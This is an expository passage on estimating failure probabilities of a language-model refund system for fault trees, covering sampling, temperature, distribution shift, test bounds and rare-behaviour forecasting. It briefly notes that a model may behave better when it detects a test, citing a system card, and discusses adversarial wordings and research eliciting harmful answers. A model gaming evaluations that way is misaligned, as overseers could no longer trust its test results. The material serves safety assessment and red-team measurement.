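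Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, compares a program's inputs to balls in an urn, with more balls for the more common inputs. The program determines which balls lead to failure, and only the draw is random.

Ashmore, who worked at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, also shows why a fault tree needs a number for software. In his example, the system fails if a program and its mechanical backup both fail, or if a third part fails alone. The backup's failure rate is 0.01 and the third part's is 0.00001. Engineers often give the software an implausibly low rate, such as 10^-31. The third part then accounts for almost all of the system's failure rate, so they try to improve it first. If the evidence supports only 0.01 for the program, the program and backup together have a rate of 0.0001, ten times that of the third part. An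 estimate within a factor of ten of the truth would be accurate enough for useful decisions about the system.

Daniels and Tudor object that the calculation requires the same chance of success on every run, and they give examples where this is false. In one, a program adds 1 to a counter each time it runs, and the counter returns to zero after 65,535. The program works 65,535 times and is then certain to fail. In another, a program can't handle 29 February. If it starts running on 1 March 2016, it will work for 35,040 hours and then fail on 29 February 2020.

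Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that both examples break the rules of the method. A Bernoulli process is a series of independent trials with the same chance of success, like tosses of one coin. An engineer has to define a trial, including its starting state. If the program resets its memory before each trial, the counter never reaches its limit. Otherwise, the trials aren't independent. In the leap-year example, the date is an input, and every future date lies outside the profile the engineer observed. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, call this a textbook mistake and no reason to give up statistics.

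The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Daniels and Tudor accept that a constant probability may be reasonable for a simple safety interlock with no memory, and Ladkin and Littlewood warn that developers who just "put in the numbers" from past operation usually get invalid results. Both sides also accept that testing cannot show in advance that aircraft software meets a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that many systems need far less reliability than this. The protection software of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England was allowed to fail on at most 1 demand in 1,000, and statistical testing eventually demonstrated with high confidence that it met this limit. Among industry standards, IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronics in general, recommends probabilistic testing, while aviation's DO-178C warns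 against treating its software levels as failure rates.

As an alternative, Daniels and Tudor recommend rigorous development and formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a program meets its specification. They say that in nearly 30 years, nobody has attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to software that was developed to the aviation standard but failed to implement its requirements. Littlewood and Strigini reply that appealing to this record is itself a statistical argument, though a vague one. The alternative isn't available for the refund model, because a proof would need an exact rule for which refunds the shop owes, and the shop doesn't have one.

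Littlewood grants that a program has no reliability apart from its environment, which is close to Tudor's point. This is no obstacle for a fault tree, because the top event happens in a particular shop with particular customers. The defenders of statistics therefore have the stronger argument that a failure probability is meaningful, though their critics are right that it is easy to get wrong.

### Two sources of chance

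An ordinary program either fails on a given input or doesn't. A language model that samples its output may fail on an input today and handle the same input correctly tomorrow. The definition therefore needs a failure probability for each input:

P = Σ q(x) p(x)

Here x is everything the model receives, including the instructions, the customer's message and the order record. The operational profile q(x) is the share of requests with that input, and p(x) is the chance that the model fails on it. The sum covers every possible input. Ladkin and Littlewood's definition is the special case in which p(x) is always 0 or 1.

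Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources of chance in test scores:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance of the answers to one question

Running the same questions again shows only how much the answers vary. The score also depends by chance on which questions are chosen. Suppose a model always gives the same answer to a given question and is right on half of all possible questions. Its score on 100 randomly chosen questions will still typically differ from 50% by about 5 percentage points.

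The distinction matters because the same P can describe very different behaviour. Suppose the refund model wrongly approves 30 percent of a difficult kind of request. It might have a 30 percent chance of error on each one, or it might always fail on 30 percent of them and never on the rest. The shop can find out by running each request several times. In the former case, taking the majority decision of three independent runs would cut the error rate to

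3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

In the latter case, extra runs would change nothing, and the shop would have to find out what the failing requests have in common. Those failures are systematic in Khlaaf's sense, but they contribute to P in the same way as the others.

Even the sampling is less random than it looks, because software draws tokens with a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same state (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*). With the same model, input, settings, generator state and arithmetic, the model makes the same mistake again. The shop treats the draw as chance because it doesn't know the generator's state, just as it treats the next message as chance because it doesn't know who will write. This fits Ladkin's view that a probability is an interpretation people impose on a situation, not something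 inherent in it. Whether a failure counts as random or systematic therefore depends partly on what the analyst has recorded.

### What temperature zero removes

A setting called *temperature* controls how much the sampling varies. The model gives every token a score z, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is the temperature and the sum covers all tokens. Hydari and Iqbal give an example much like the refund system, in which a support agent chooses among four actions with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. For simplicity, they treat each action as one token.

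| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask a question | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |

The formula doesn't work at T = 0, so the software normally takes the token with the highest score instead. Here the agent would always look up the order. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 therefore cuts the chance of failure from 0.363 to 0 if looking up the order is the right action, but raises it from 0.798 to 1 if the agent should have escalated the case.

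Temperature zero therefore pushes each p(x) to 0 or 1, and P can go up or down. Wang also notes that lowering the temperature changes the average score as well as the spread. If the shop measured 0.004 at temperature 1, it has to measure again after changing the setting.

Like the program in the older dispute, a model at temperature zero gives a fixed response to each message, but which message comes next is uncertain.

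The responses are not perfectly fixed either, because rounding can vary with batch size. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test that ran one prompt through Qwen3-8B at temperature zero in five different batches. The output from a batch of eight identical prompts diverged from the original at token 58, while the outputs from the three larger batches matched the original. A test of one prompt cannot establish how often such changes happen. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, and also found differences in the outputs. Calculating with more digits almost eliminated the variation.

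*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that rounding matters only when two tokens are nearly tied. A borderline refund could therefore go either way depending on how busy the server is. Other customers' requests then act as an input that the shop doesn't record. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a similar surprise with ordinary software. Its developers had assured the assessors that it didn't depend on GPS signals, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

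### The refund system with two kinds of request

Suppose 99 percent of the shop's requests are easy and the first model wrongly proposes a refund on 0.1 percent of them. The other 1 percent are hard, such as claims that a parcel never arrived, and the model errs on 30 percent of those. Then

P = 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.00399

which is almost exactly the 0.004 in the refund tree. Now suppose a strike at the parcel carrier raises the share of hard requests to 10 percent:

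P = 0.90 × 0.001 + 0.10 × 0.3 = 0.0309

The failure probability is nearly eight times as high, although the model is the same and handles each kind of request as well as before.

| Wrong proposals per 100,000 requests | Before the strike | During the strike |
|---|---|---|
| From easy requests | 99 | 90 |
| From hard requests | 300 | 3,000 |
| Total | 399 | 3,090 |

An engineer who saw only the totals would probably suspect that the provider had changed the model. With a separate error rate for each kind of request, as in the worksheet, the shop can avoid the confusion by recalculating P when the mix changes. If h is the share of hard requests, then

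P = 0.001 + 0.299h

The earlier error budget allowed the first model at most 225 wrong proposals in 100,000 requests, assuming the second model's error rate stayed at 0.004. Under the formula, the first model meets that limit if hard requests make up less than about 0.42 percent of the total. Before the strike, the shop could therefore also meet its target without improving the model, by having the harness send more than half of the hard requests to an employee.

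This calculation assumes that the hard requests during the strike resemble the earlier ones, but customers might start quoting news reports or asking for refunds before the parcel is late. Littlewood warned in 2000 that engineers couldn't test a program in one environment and use reliability models to predict its reliability in another. Dividing requests into kinds makes such a prediction possible only if the model's error rate within each kind stays the same.

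### What ends the number's validity

The 0.004 is a property of the model version, the harness and the operational profile together. For example, if the shop changes the harness to include the delivery record in the prompt, the hard requests may become easy, and the old figure no longer applies.

The figure also stops being valid when the model version changes. Providers may switch versions silently, so OpenAI supplies a "system fingerprint" to help customers track such changes, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes. Daniels and Tudor say that a reliability claim holds only for the version tested and the hardware it ran on. Upgrading therefore means losing evidence of reliability. Ladkin describes a company whose sensors haven't failed for software reasons in decades. A newer standard would nominally require the company to rewrite the software before using the sensors in a new safety-critical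 application. The rewritten software might be just as good, but it would have little operating history. Likewise, a refund model's successor may have a lower P, but the shop's records cover only the old model.

Changes in the profile can be harder to notice than the strike. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the future mix of inputs be identical to the past one. They describe critical software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a special combination of inputs. The operating records contain no example of that combination, because nobody thought it relevant. If a new customer's equipment occasionally produces that combination, the software fails, even though the two profiles match in every other respect.

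The shop does not need the old and new mixes to be identical. If they differ on only 1 request in 10,000, P can change by at most 0.0001, because in the worst case the model fails on all of the new requests and would have handled all of the ones they replaced. That change hardly matters when P is 0.004, but it could put a system that may fail only once in a million demands far over its limit.

The limit of 0.0001 holds only if each request starts from the same state. The original refund system meets this condition because its harness builds a fresh prompt for each request. An agent that keeps a record of earlier customers doesn't, because one bad entry in its memory could affect every later decision, much like the counter in Daniels and Tudor's example. If an agent's memory is cleared after each conversation, the shop can treat the whole conversation as one demand. Ladkin and Littlewood do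 the same for software that resets itself after a series of inputs.

Adversaries make the measured P least reliable, because they choose the inputs. Past requests include some fraud, so P already covers ordinary lies. But suppose somebody discovers a new wording that makes the first model propose an undeserved refund 90 percent of the time. No past request used that wording, so it contributed nothing to P. If it spreads on a web forum until 0.5 percent of requests contain it, P rises from 0.00399 to about 0.0085.

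Repeated attempts also help the adversary. If the model samples its output and a false claim has a 30 percent chance of getting a proposal, a customer who sends it five times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83 percent. At temperature zero, repeating the same message rarely helps, but a wording that works once will usually keep working. The harness can limit the damage by accepting only one claim per order, which is another reason to treat the failure probability as a property of the whole system.

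Ladkin accepts that unusual inputs are no problem for the statistics when they arrive by chance, but make modelling difficult when they don't. An adversary's inputs don't arrive by chance, because each success makes another attempt more likely. For those requests, the shop needs to know the highest p(x) that anyone can find, and it can learn almost nothing about that from a low average.

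## Estimating the probabilities

The refund shop's error budget allows the first model at most 225 wrong proposals in 100,000 requests, a failure probability of 0.00225. To test whether the model meets this limit, the shop can send it requests and count the wrong proposals. Even a count of zero leaves some doubt, though less as the number of requests grows.

### Counting clean trials

If the model fails on each request with probability p, independently of the others, it gets through n requests without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives

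p ≈ 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If p were higher than 3/n, the test would have turned up at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time. Statisticians therefore call 3/n a 95 percent upper bound. The true value may be far lower.

| Limit | What it applies to | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00225 | First model's wrong proposals | 1,330 |
| 0.00001 | Wrong refunds from the whole system | 300,000 |
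| 0.000001 | Payment tool faults | 3,000,000 |

The payment tool needs the most trials but is the easiest to test, because ordinary code can check whether it sent the right amount to the right account. A person has to judge whether the shop owed each refund. At five minutes each, 1,330 judgments take about 111 hours, while 300,000 would take one person more than 12 years of full-time work.

A model can meet the limit and still fail the test. If its true failure probability is 0.001, less than half the limit, it has only a 26 percent chance of getting through 1,330 trials without a failure. The shop can allow for this by accepting one failure, which raises the number of trials to about 2,100. It should choose the rule before testing, since a team that keeps testing until the results look good will sometimes approve a bad model by luck.

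A clean test is also weaker evidence about the future than it may seem. Suppose an engineer treats every value of p as equally likely before testing. After n clean trials, the chance that the next n are also clean is (n + 1) / (2n + 1), or about one half for large n.

The bound holds only for the mix of requests in the test. A clean test from before the strike at the parcel carrier, for example, would have given little assurance about failures during the strike. A model that behaves better when it detects a test can also pass trials that don't represent its work for customers. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports that the model showed more signs of detecting that it was being evaluated.

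### The limits for critical software

Engineers met the same arithmetic in a harsher form when they put software in aircraft. Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for about 10 billion hours on average before it fails. They calculated how long a test would take to produce a single failure:

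| Copies running at once | Expected length of the test |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure is very little evidence, so a convincing test would take longer still.

Developers had hoped to shorten the wait with *reliability growth models*, which extrapolate from the improvement after each bug fix. Butler and Finelli tried this on published data from a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one fix to 0.0008 after six. At ten inputs a second, the one-in-a-billion target requires a failure probability per input of about 3 in a million billion. The trend reaches that level after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

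Butler and Finelli found an exception. A system that receives few inputs in service, but that engineers can test quickly, needs much less testing time. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system with one input an hour needs 31.7 years of testing to meet the same target, and a system with one input a month needs 16 days. They set this case aside because such systems aren't usually real-time systems. The refund system is much closer to this exception than to an aircraft, since the shop can replay a month's requests in an afternoon on rented computers. But Butler and Finelli also point out that someone must determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes much longer than running the program. This checking accounts for nearly all of the shop's testing cost.

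In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined a similar requirement for some aircraft equipment, a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. They considered other kinds of evidence as well as testing, including redundancy and good engineering practice. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they say that combining the evidence supports stronger claims, but that these would still fall short of some real requirements, often by several orders of magnitude. Requirements had meanwhile become stricter. The protection system of the proposed UK EPR reactor was supposed to fail on at most one demand in a billion, compared with one in 10 million for the whole protection system at Sizewell B.

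Littlewood and Strigini say their 1993 paper did not set a fixed limit, though other writers often cite it for one of about 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The reliability a team can show depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence the team wants, and cheaper computing has made much longer tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini say that as tests get longer, the main doubt shifts from whether there were enough trials to whether the test equipment and the *oracle* (the method of deciding which outputs are correct) can be trusted.

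The shop would run into this problem if it replaced its human checkers with a language model. Suppose this grader catches a share s of the real failures. After n trials with no failure reported, the upper bound is

p ≈ 3 / (s × n)

If the grader misses half the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles, so 1,330 trials with no detected failures give a bound of 0.0045. False alarms are easier to handle. If the grader wrongly flags 1 correct answer in 200, it flags about seven in the test, and a person can recheck those in half an hour. To estimate s, the grader's detection rate, the shop has to plant known failures among the test cases and count how many the grader catches.

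### Forecasting the worst request

When the shop faces an adversary, it needs to know about the worst request, not the average one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how bad the worst request will be among many more requests than anyone has tested. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

They start from the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour, which they call its *elicitation probability*. It corresponds to p(x), the model's chance of failing on input x. A query that fails to produce the behaviour once may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000, and this number is much more informative than a single pass. The forecast then takes five steps:

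1. Draw m test queries from the same source as the queries in real use, and estimate p for each.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, calculate S, the share of test queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, through those ten points.
5. For n queries in real use, set S to 1/n, read the score off the line, and convert it back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

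The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, log S falls linearly as the score rises. The method assumes that elicitation probabilities have this shape.

Suppose the shop tests 1,000 missing-parcel claims many times each. The top 1 percent of claims fool the first model at least 0.1 percent of the time, and the top 0.1 percent fool it at least 1 percent of the time. Between these two points, −log p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If the line is straight, each further tenfold increase in claims reduces −log p by another third.

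| Number of claims | Expected chance that the worst one fools the model | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.046 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.13 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 queries. In most experiments, they measured the probability that the target model would write one particular harmful sentence, because they could calculate it from the token probabilities without generating replies. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results on up to 90,000 other queries. Their baseline was a log-normal forecast, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

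The errors below are in powers of ten, so an average error of 1 means a typical forecast is wrong by a factor of ten.

| What they forecast | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

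Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the settings for the worst query, 72 percent were, which makes the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude surprisingly large. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have been wrong by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so the average absolute error was still below 0.02. But a fault tree multiplies the probabilities in a cut set, so an error of a factor of 3,000 in one of them makes the cut set's probability wrong by the same factor.

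The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the risk from the worst query 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the log-normal baseline. This is reassuring because overestimating a risk is usually safer than underestimating it.

They also ran a smaller test with actual replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling each of 10,000 queries 100 or 500 times. In three cases out of four, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. This test is closer to what the shop would have to do, and it took at least a million replies.

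All these forecasts assume that real queries come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt to the model. The shop could use the method to predict the most successful of next year's ordinary false claims, but the prediction wouldn't cover a new trick that spreads on a web forum.

### Making rare outputs common

Estimating p(x) for a single request can take a lot of computation if failures are rare. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first measured how much ordinary tests miss. They put 313 harmful questions to five small open models without trying to trick the models into answering. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the questions when it always took the most likely token. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each question, it gave at least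 one harmful answer to 74 percent of them.

To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, they use *importance sampling*. They make an unsafe version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, sample from that version, and correct for the difference by giving each harmful answer the weight

weight = probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

The average weight, counting harmless answers as zero, estimates the original model's probability of a harmful answer. Suppose the original gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the unsafe version gives it once in 10. Each such answer has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 50 are harmful, and the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500 = 0.0001. A set of 500 samples from the original model would contain no harmful answers 95 percent of the time.

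They create the unsafe version by *activation steering*, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal calculations as it runs. If the unsafe version differs too much from the original, a few answers get enormous weights and the estimates become erratic. To limit the difference, they blend the unsafe version's token probabilities with the original's, or switch back to the original after the first few tokens, and search for the settings that give the steadiest estimates.

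The method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer, and it could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The comparison is weak below that level. By the 3/n rule, 10,000 samples with no harmful answers show only that the probability is below 0.0003, and Angell and colleagues left out the questions for which ordinary sampling found no harmful answers. Their estimate for one question put to the Phi-4 model is 5 in a trillion, which no feasible amount of ordinary sampling could check. They also use a language model to judge which answers are harmful, and they acknowledge that such judges make mistakes.

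Their most useful finding for the shop is that rewording a question can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. They had another model rewrite each question 25 times without trying to make it more effective at producing one. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the most effective rewrite raised Phi-4's chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19 percent. An engineer who measures p(x) very precisely for one message can therefore still know almost nothing about p(x) when a customer words the same request differently.

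For the same reason, this method can reduce the work on the fault tree by less than the factor of 10 to 20. The probability of basic event A is an average over requests, and importance sampling reduces only the uncertainty about each request, so the shop still has to test many different ones. The method also requires the model's weights, which a shop that buys its model as an online service doesn't have.

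*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) deals with the opposite case, in which the model always gives the same output for a given input and only the input varies. It estimates how often a particular token will be the model's top choice on random inputs, for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

*Adaptive multilevel splitting* divides one rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a population of internal states that the model might reach before choosing a token, and scores each by how close the target token is to being the top choice. It discards the low-scoring states, copies the high-scoring ones, and changes the copies at random while keeping their scores from falling below the current threshold. It then raises the threshold and repeats until the target token is the top choice. If a tenth of the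 population remains after each of six rounds, the estimated probability is 0.1^6, or one in a million.

They tested this on models with one to four layers. Earlier researchers had established the true frequencies for these models by running about 4.3 billion random inputs. Two baselines that search for suitable inputs often found none for the rarest tokens, so they estimated a probability of zero. A third baseline, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which mixes parts of different internal states as if they were independent, tended to overestimate.

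The best method depended on how Parulekar and Liu scored the errors. When they penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting did better than the third baseline on the one-layer and four-layer models and about the same on the two-layer model. When they penalized underestimates heavily, the baseline did better because it tends to overestimate. A safety engineer would probably choose the heavier penalty, for the same reason that fault tree software adds up the probabilities of cut sets even though the sum is slightly too high.

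Parulekar and Liu say that the method doesn't certify a model as safe. It relies on an approximate description of the model's internal states, and some of the states it explores may not correspond to any possible text. It also takes more computation than the third baseline. The true frequencies of the rarest events are uncertain too, since an event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs. A wrong refund is much harder to define than a single token, so the shop can't use this method yet.

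### Measuring an agent's reliability

A failure probability leaves out much of what the shop would want to know about an agent, such as whether it fails on the same requests each time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes 12 reliability measures in four groups, based on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries.

| Group | What the measures compare |
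|---|---|
| Consistency | Results, sequences of actions and costs when the same task runs several times |
| Robustness | Accuracy with and without tool faults, changed data formats or reworded instructions |
| Predictability | The agent's stated confidence and its actual success |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

Consistency of results can be measured by running each task several times and calculating (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. With five runs, an agent that succeeds every time scores 1, four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. An agent that fails all five times also scores 1, because its users can predict the result. The measure thus distinguishes an agent that has a 30 percent chance of failing each task from one that always fails the same 30 percent of tasks.

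The tests covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest. The tasks came from GAIA, a set of 165 research and file-handling problems, and from the airline part of τ-bench, which uses simulated customers. Each task ran five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The tests also included five rewordings of each task and tool failures introduced with a probability of 0.2.

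Accuracy rose much faster over the two years than reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Most models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when instructions were rephrased. Newer models gave more accurate confidence estimates, although on GAIA they were no better at giving failures lower confidence than successes. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task.

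For the refund shop, the most relevant result is that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench in every model, even though the newest models broke far fewer rules overall. Rabanser and colleagues define safety as

safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of the violations

which subtracts from 1 the same product that Pan and colleagues use for risk. They keep this number out of the overall reliability score so that good results elsewhere can't hide a rare disaster. But severity has only three values, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so a violation can count for at most four times as much as another. A wrong refund of 2,000 dollars costs 100 times as much as one of 20.

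These measures can help the shop choose between agents, but they can't supply the probability for its fault tree. Earlier researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26. If an agent completed all 26 without a violation, the upper bound on its violation rate would still be about 11 percent, nearly 50 times the shop's limit. Running each task five times adds little, because the repeats use the same 26 situations.

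The faulty answer keys had also distorted the results. On the clean tasks, accuracy was higher and the agents' confidence matched their success better, because an agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident when the key is wrong.

### From a hazard study to a measured event

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) shows every step from hazard analysis to measured probability for an earlier kind of AI, an image recognition model. The model is part of a simulated underwater robot that inspects pipelines and cables. It identifies the objects around the robot, and other software uses the results to plan a path.

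The analysis began with a hazard and operability study that covered, among other points, the flow of data from the recognition model to the path planner. Under the guide words "wrong value", the study listed a misclassified object as a possible cause, with erratic navigation, a collision or an unsafe distance from the equipment among the consequences. A row in a hazard study can mix several causes and consequences that don't all belong together, so the next step linked cause and effect in a chain of events. The chain became one branch of a fault tree, with the misclassification as a basic event and the loss of a safe distance as the top event.

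To measure the basic event, they divided the possible inputs into small cells and used a formula like the one for P in the previous section:

P(misclassification) = Σ (chance that an input falls in the cell) × (chance of an error within the cell)

The first factor comes from the operational profile, which the researchers estimated from collected images. To estimate the second, they made many small changes to an image and counted how often the model's answer became wrong. A camera image has far too many possible cells, so for the robot they compressed each image to eight numbers before estimating the profile, then tested only a random sample of cells.

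Dong and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a simpler problem, in which a model classifies points on a square divided into 62,500 cells. They estimate the probability of misclassification at 0.004891, with a 97.5 percent upper bound of 0.004899. The narrow margin is misleading because it covers only sampling uncertainty and depends on several assumptions. One is that the model's most common answer is correct in cells that contain no data, so the method can't detect when the model is consistently wrong in one of those cells. The same model made errors on 1.8 percent of its test points, nearly four times the estimate. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's robustness, but the assumption about empty cells could also explain some of it.

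They didn't calculate a probability for the top event and had no target to compare it with. They suggested requiring the robot to be as safe as human divers or remote operators, but found that few records of human performance existed.

The approach is hard to transfer to language. It relies on the observation that images of different objects differ by some minimum amount, so that every image in a small enough cell has the same correct label. Customers' messages have no such minimum. "The parcel arrived" and "the parcel never arrived" differ by one word, but the shop owes a refund only in the second case.

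### Judgement in bands

Some harms have no past incidents from which to estimate a probability. Nuclear and aerospace engineers estimate the likelihood and severity of rare accidents with *probabilistic risk assessment*, which combines fault trees with other methods. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that the usual version doesn't suit general-purpose AI. Engineers can calculate the reliability of a power grid from the known failure rates of its transformers and breakers, but a neural network has no parts with known failure rates, and an AI system may fail in ways its designers never considered.

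PRA for AI starts from features of the system instead of its parts. Assessors sort these features into capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances (what the system has the means to do) and impact domains (the areas of life it could affect). For the refund model, these could be its ability to interpret a customer's story, its knowledge of the refund policy, its access to the payment tool, and customers' money. The assessors look for hazards from competence and incompetence in each category. They then trace pathways forward from the system's features to possible harms and backward from the harms.

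Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to estimate each probability as a band, typically a factor of ten wide, and to give the evidence and assumptions behind it. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card. Bands avoid the false precision of a figure such as 0.004 when nobody has measured the probability, but they widen quickly when assessors multiply them. If a pathway has three steps, each with a probability between 0.01 and 0.1, the probability of the whole pathway lies between one in a million and one in 1,000. An assessor who reports a narrower band for the whole pathway must be relying on other evidence and should say what it is.

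*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts on such methods. It concentrates on catastrophic risks, including AI-assisted cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and compares two proposals. The first is *scenario-based estimation*, in which a team maps the routes from a hazard to a harm, then estimates how likely and how severe each is. The second uses *Bayesian networks* to set risk thresholds. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows lead to each event from its direct causes, and each event has a probability for every combination of those causes.

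Jackson and colleagues see two main advantages in the networks. The networks can represent dependence, as when the second stage of a cyberattack is possible only after the first has succeeded, and analysts can update them as evidence arrives. The drawbacks are that they need a lot of computation and many probabilities as inputs, such as 32 for an event with five yes-or-no causes.

Updating an initial estimate with test results can reduce the amount of testing needed, but the result depends partly on that estimate. Suppose an engineer thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a new model fails on 0.1 percent of requests and a 20 percent chance that it fails on 1 percent. The average failure rate is 0.28 percent, which is over the shop's limit of 0.225 percent. The model then completes 500 trials without a failure. A model with the higher failure rate would do this less than 1 percent of the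 time, so the probability of that rate falls from 20 percent to about 0.3 percent, and the average falls to 0.102 percent, which is under the limit.

The model now seems to meet the limit after 500 trials instead of 1,330. The trials alone support only 3/500, or 0.006, and the rest of the evidence is the engineer's belief that no other failure rate is possible. That belief may be reasonable if it comes from records of ten earlier versions, but if it is a guess, the shop is using a guess in place of 830 trials.

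Jackson and colleagues say one limit of Bayesian networks is that it is hard to get well-calibrated estimates from experts. When calibrated experts say they are 80 percent sure, they are right about 80 percent of the time. Weather forecasters can learn calibration because they find out the next day whether it rained. An expert on catastrophes that haven't happened gets no such feedback, and may stay overconfident for an entire career. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle near 1 in 100,000, but they had seen only 24 successful flights before Challenger. The shop can test its staff by asking them to predict next week's complaints, and then give more weight to the estimates of those who do well. But this doesn't show how well the same people judge much rarer failures.

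### Safety factors and ranges

A team that can test only with simulated customers may multiply the measured failure rate by a *safety factor*, much as engineers design a beam to carry several times its expected load. If the first model fails once in 2,000 simulated requests, its measured failure rate is 0.0005. A safety factor of 4 raises the estimate to 0.002, just inside the limit.

The calculation mistakenly applies the factor of four to the measured failure rate. One failure in 2,000 trials has a 95 percent upper bound of about 0.0024, which is over the limit even without allowing for the difference between simulated and real customers. The shop should apply the factor to this upper bound, which gives 0.0095. Another problem with using the measured rate is that the estimate would be zero whenever the model made no mistakes in the trials.

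The factor also needs evidence. The shop could compare the simulated and real failure rates of earlier models and use the largest ratio it finds. Without that comparison, 4 is a guess, and the carrier strike alone would have required a factor of nearly 8.

A more cautious team can report the full range of failure rates that its records allow. Suppose the shop has records of 10,000 requests. It checked the proposals for 9,000 of them and found 18 wrong, but never checked the other 1,000. The failure rate is 0.0018 if all the unchecked proposals were right and 0.1018 if all were wrong. An engineer who assumes that the unchecked proposals resemble the checked ones would report 0.002, but the shop may have left them unchecked because they were hard to judge.

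Entering both ends of the range in the fault tree gives about 8 and 408 wrong refunds per million requests, assuming the second model errs independently at its rate of 0.004. The shop's target of 10 per million falls between these figures, so the records aren't enough to tell whether the system meets it.

The shop can narrow the range by checking the open cases. If it checks a random 100 of the 1,000 open cases and all are correct, it can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 28 are wrong. The upper end of the range then falls to about 19 wrong refunds per million, still nearly twice the target of 10. To get below the target, the shop would have to check about 450 of the open cases and find no mistakes.

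## When two models fail together

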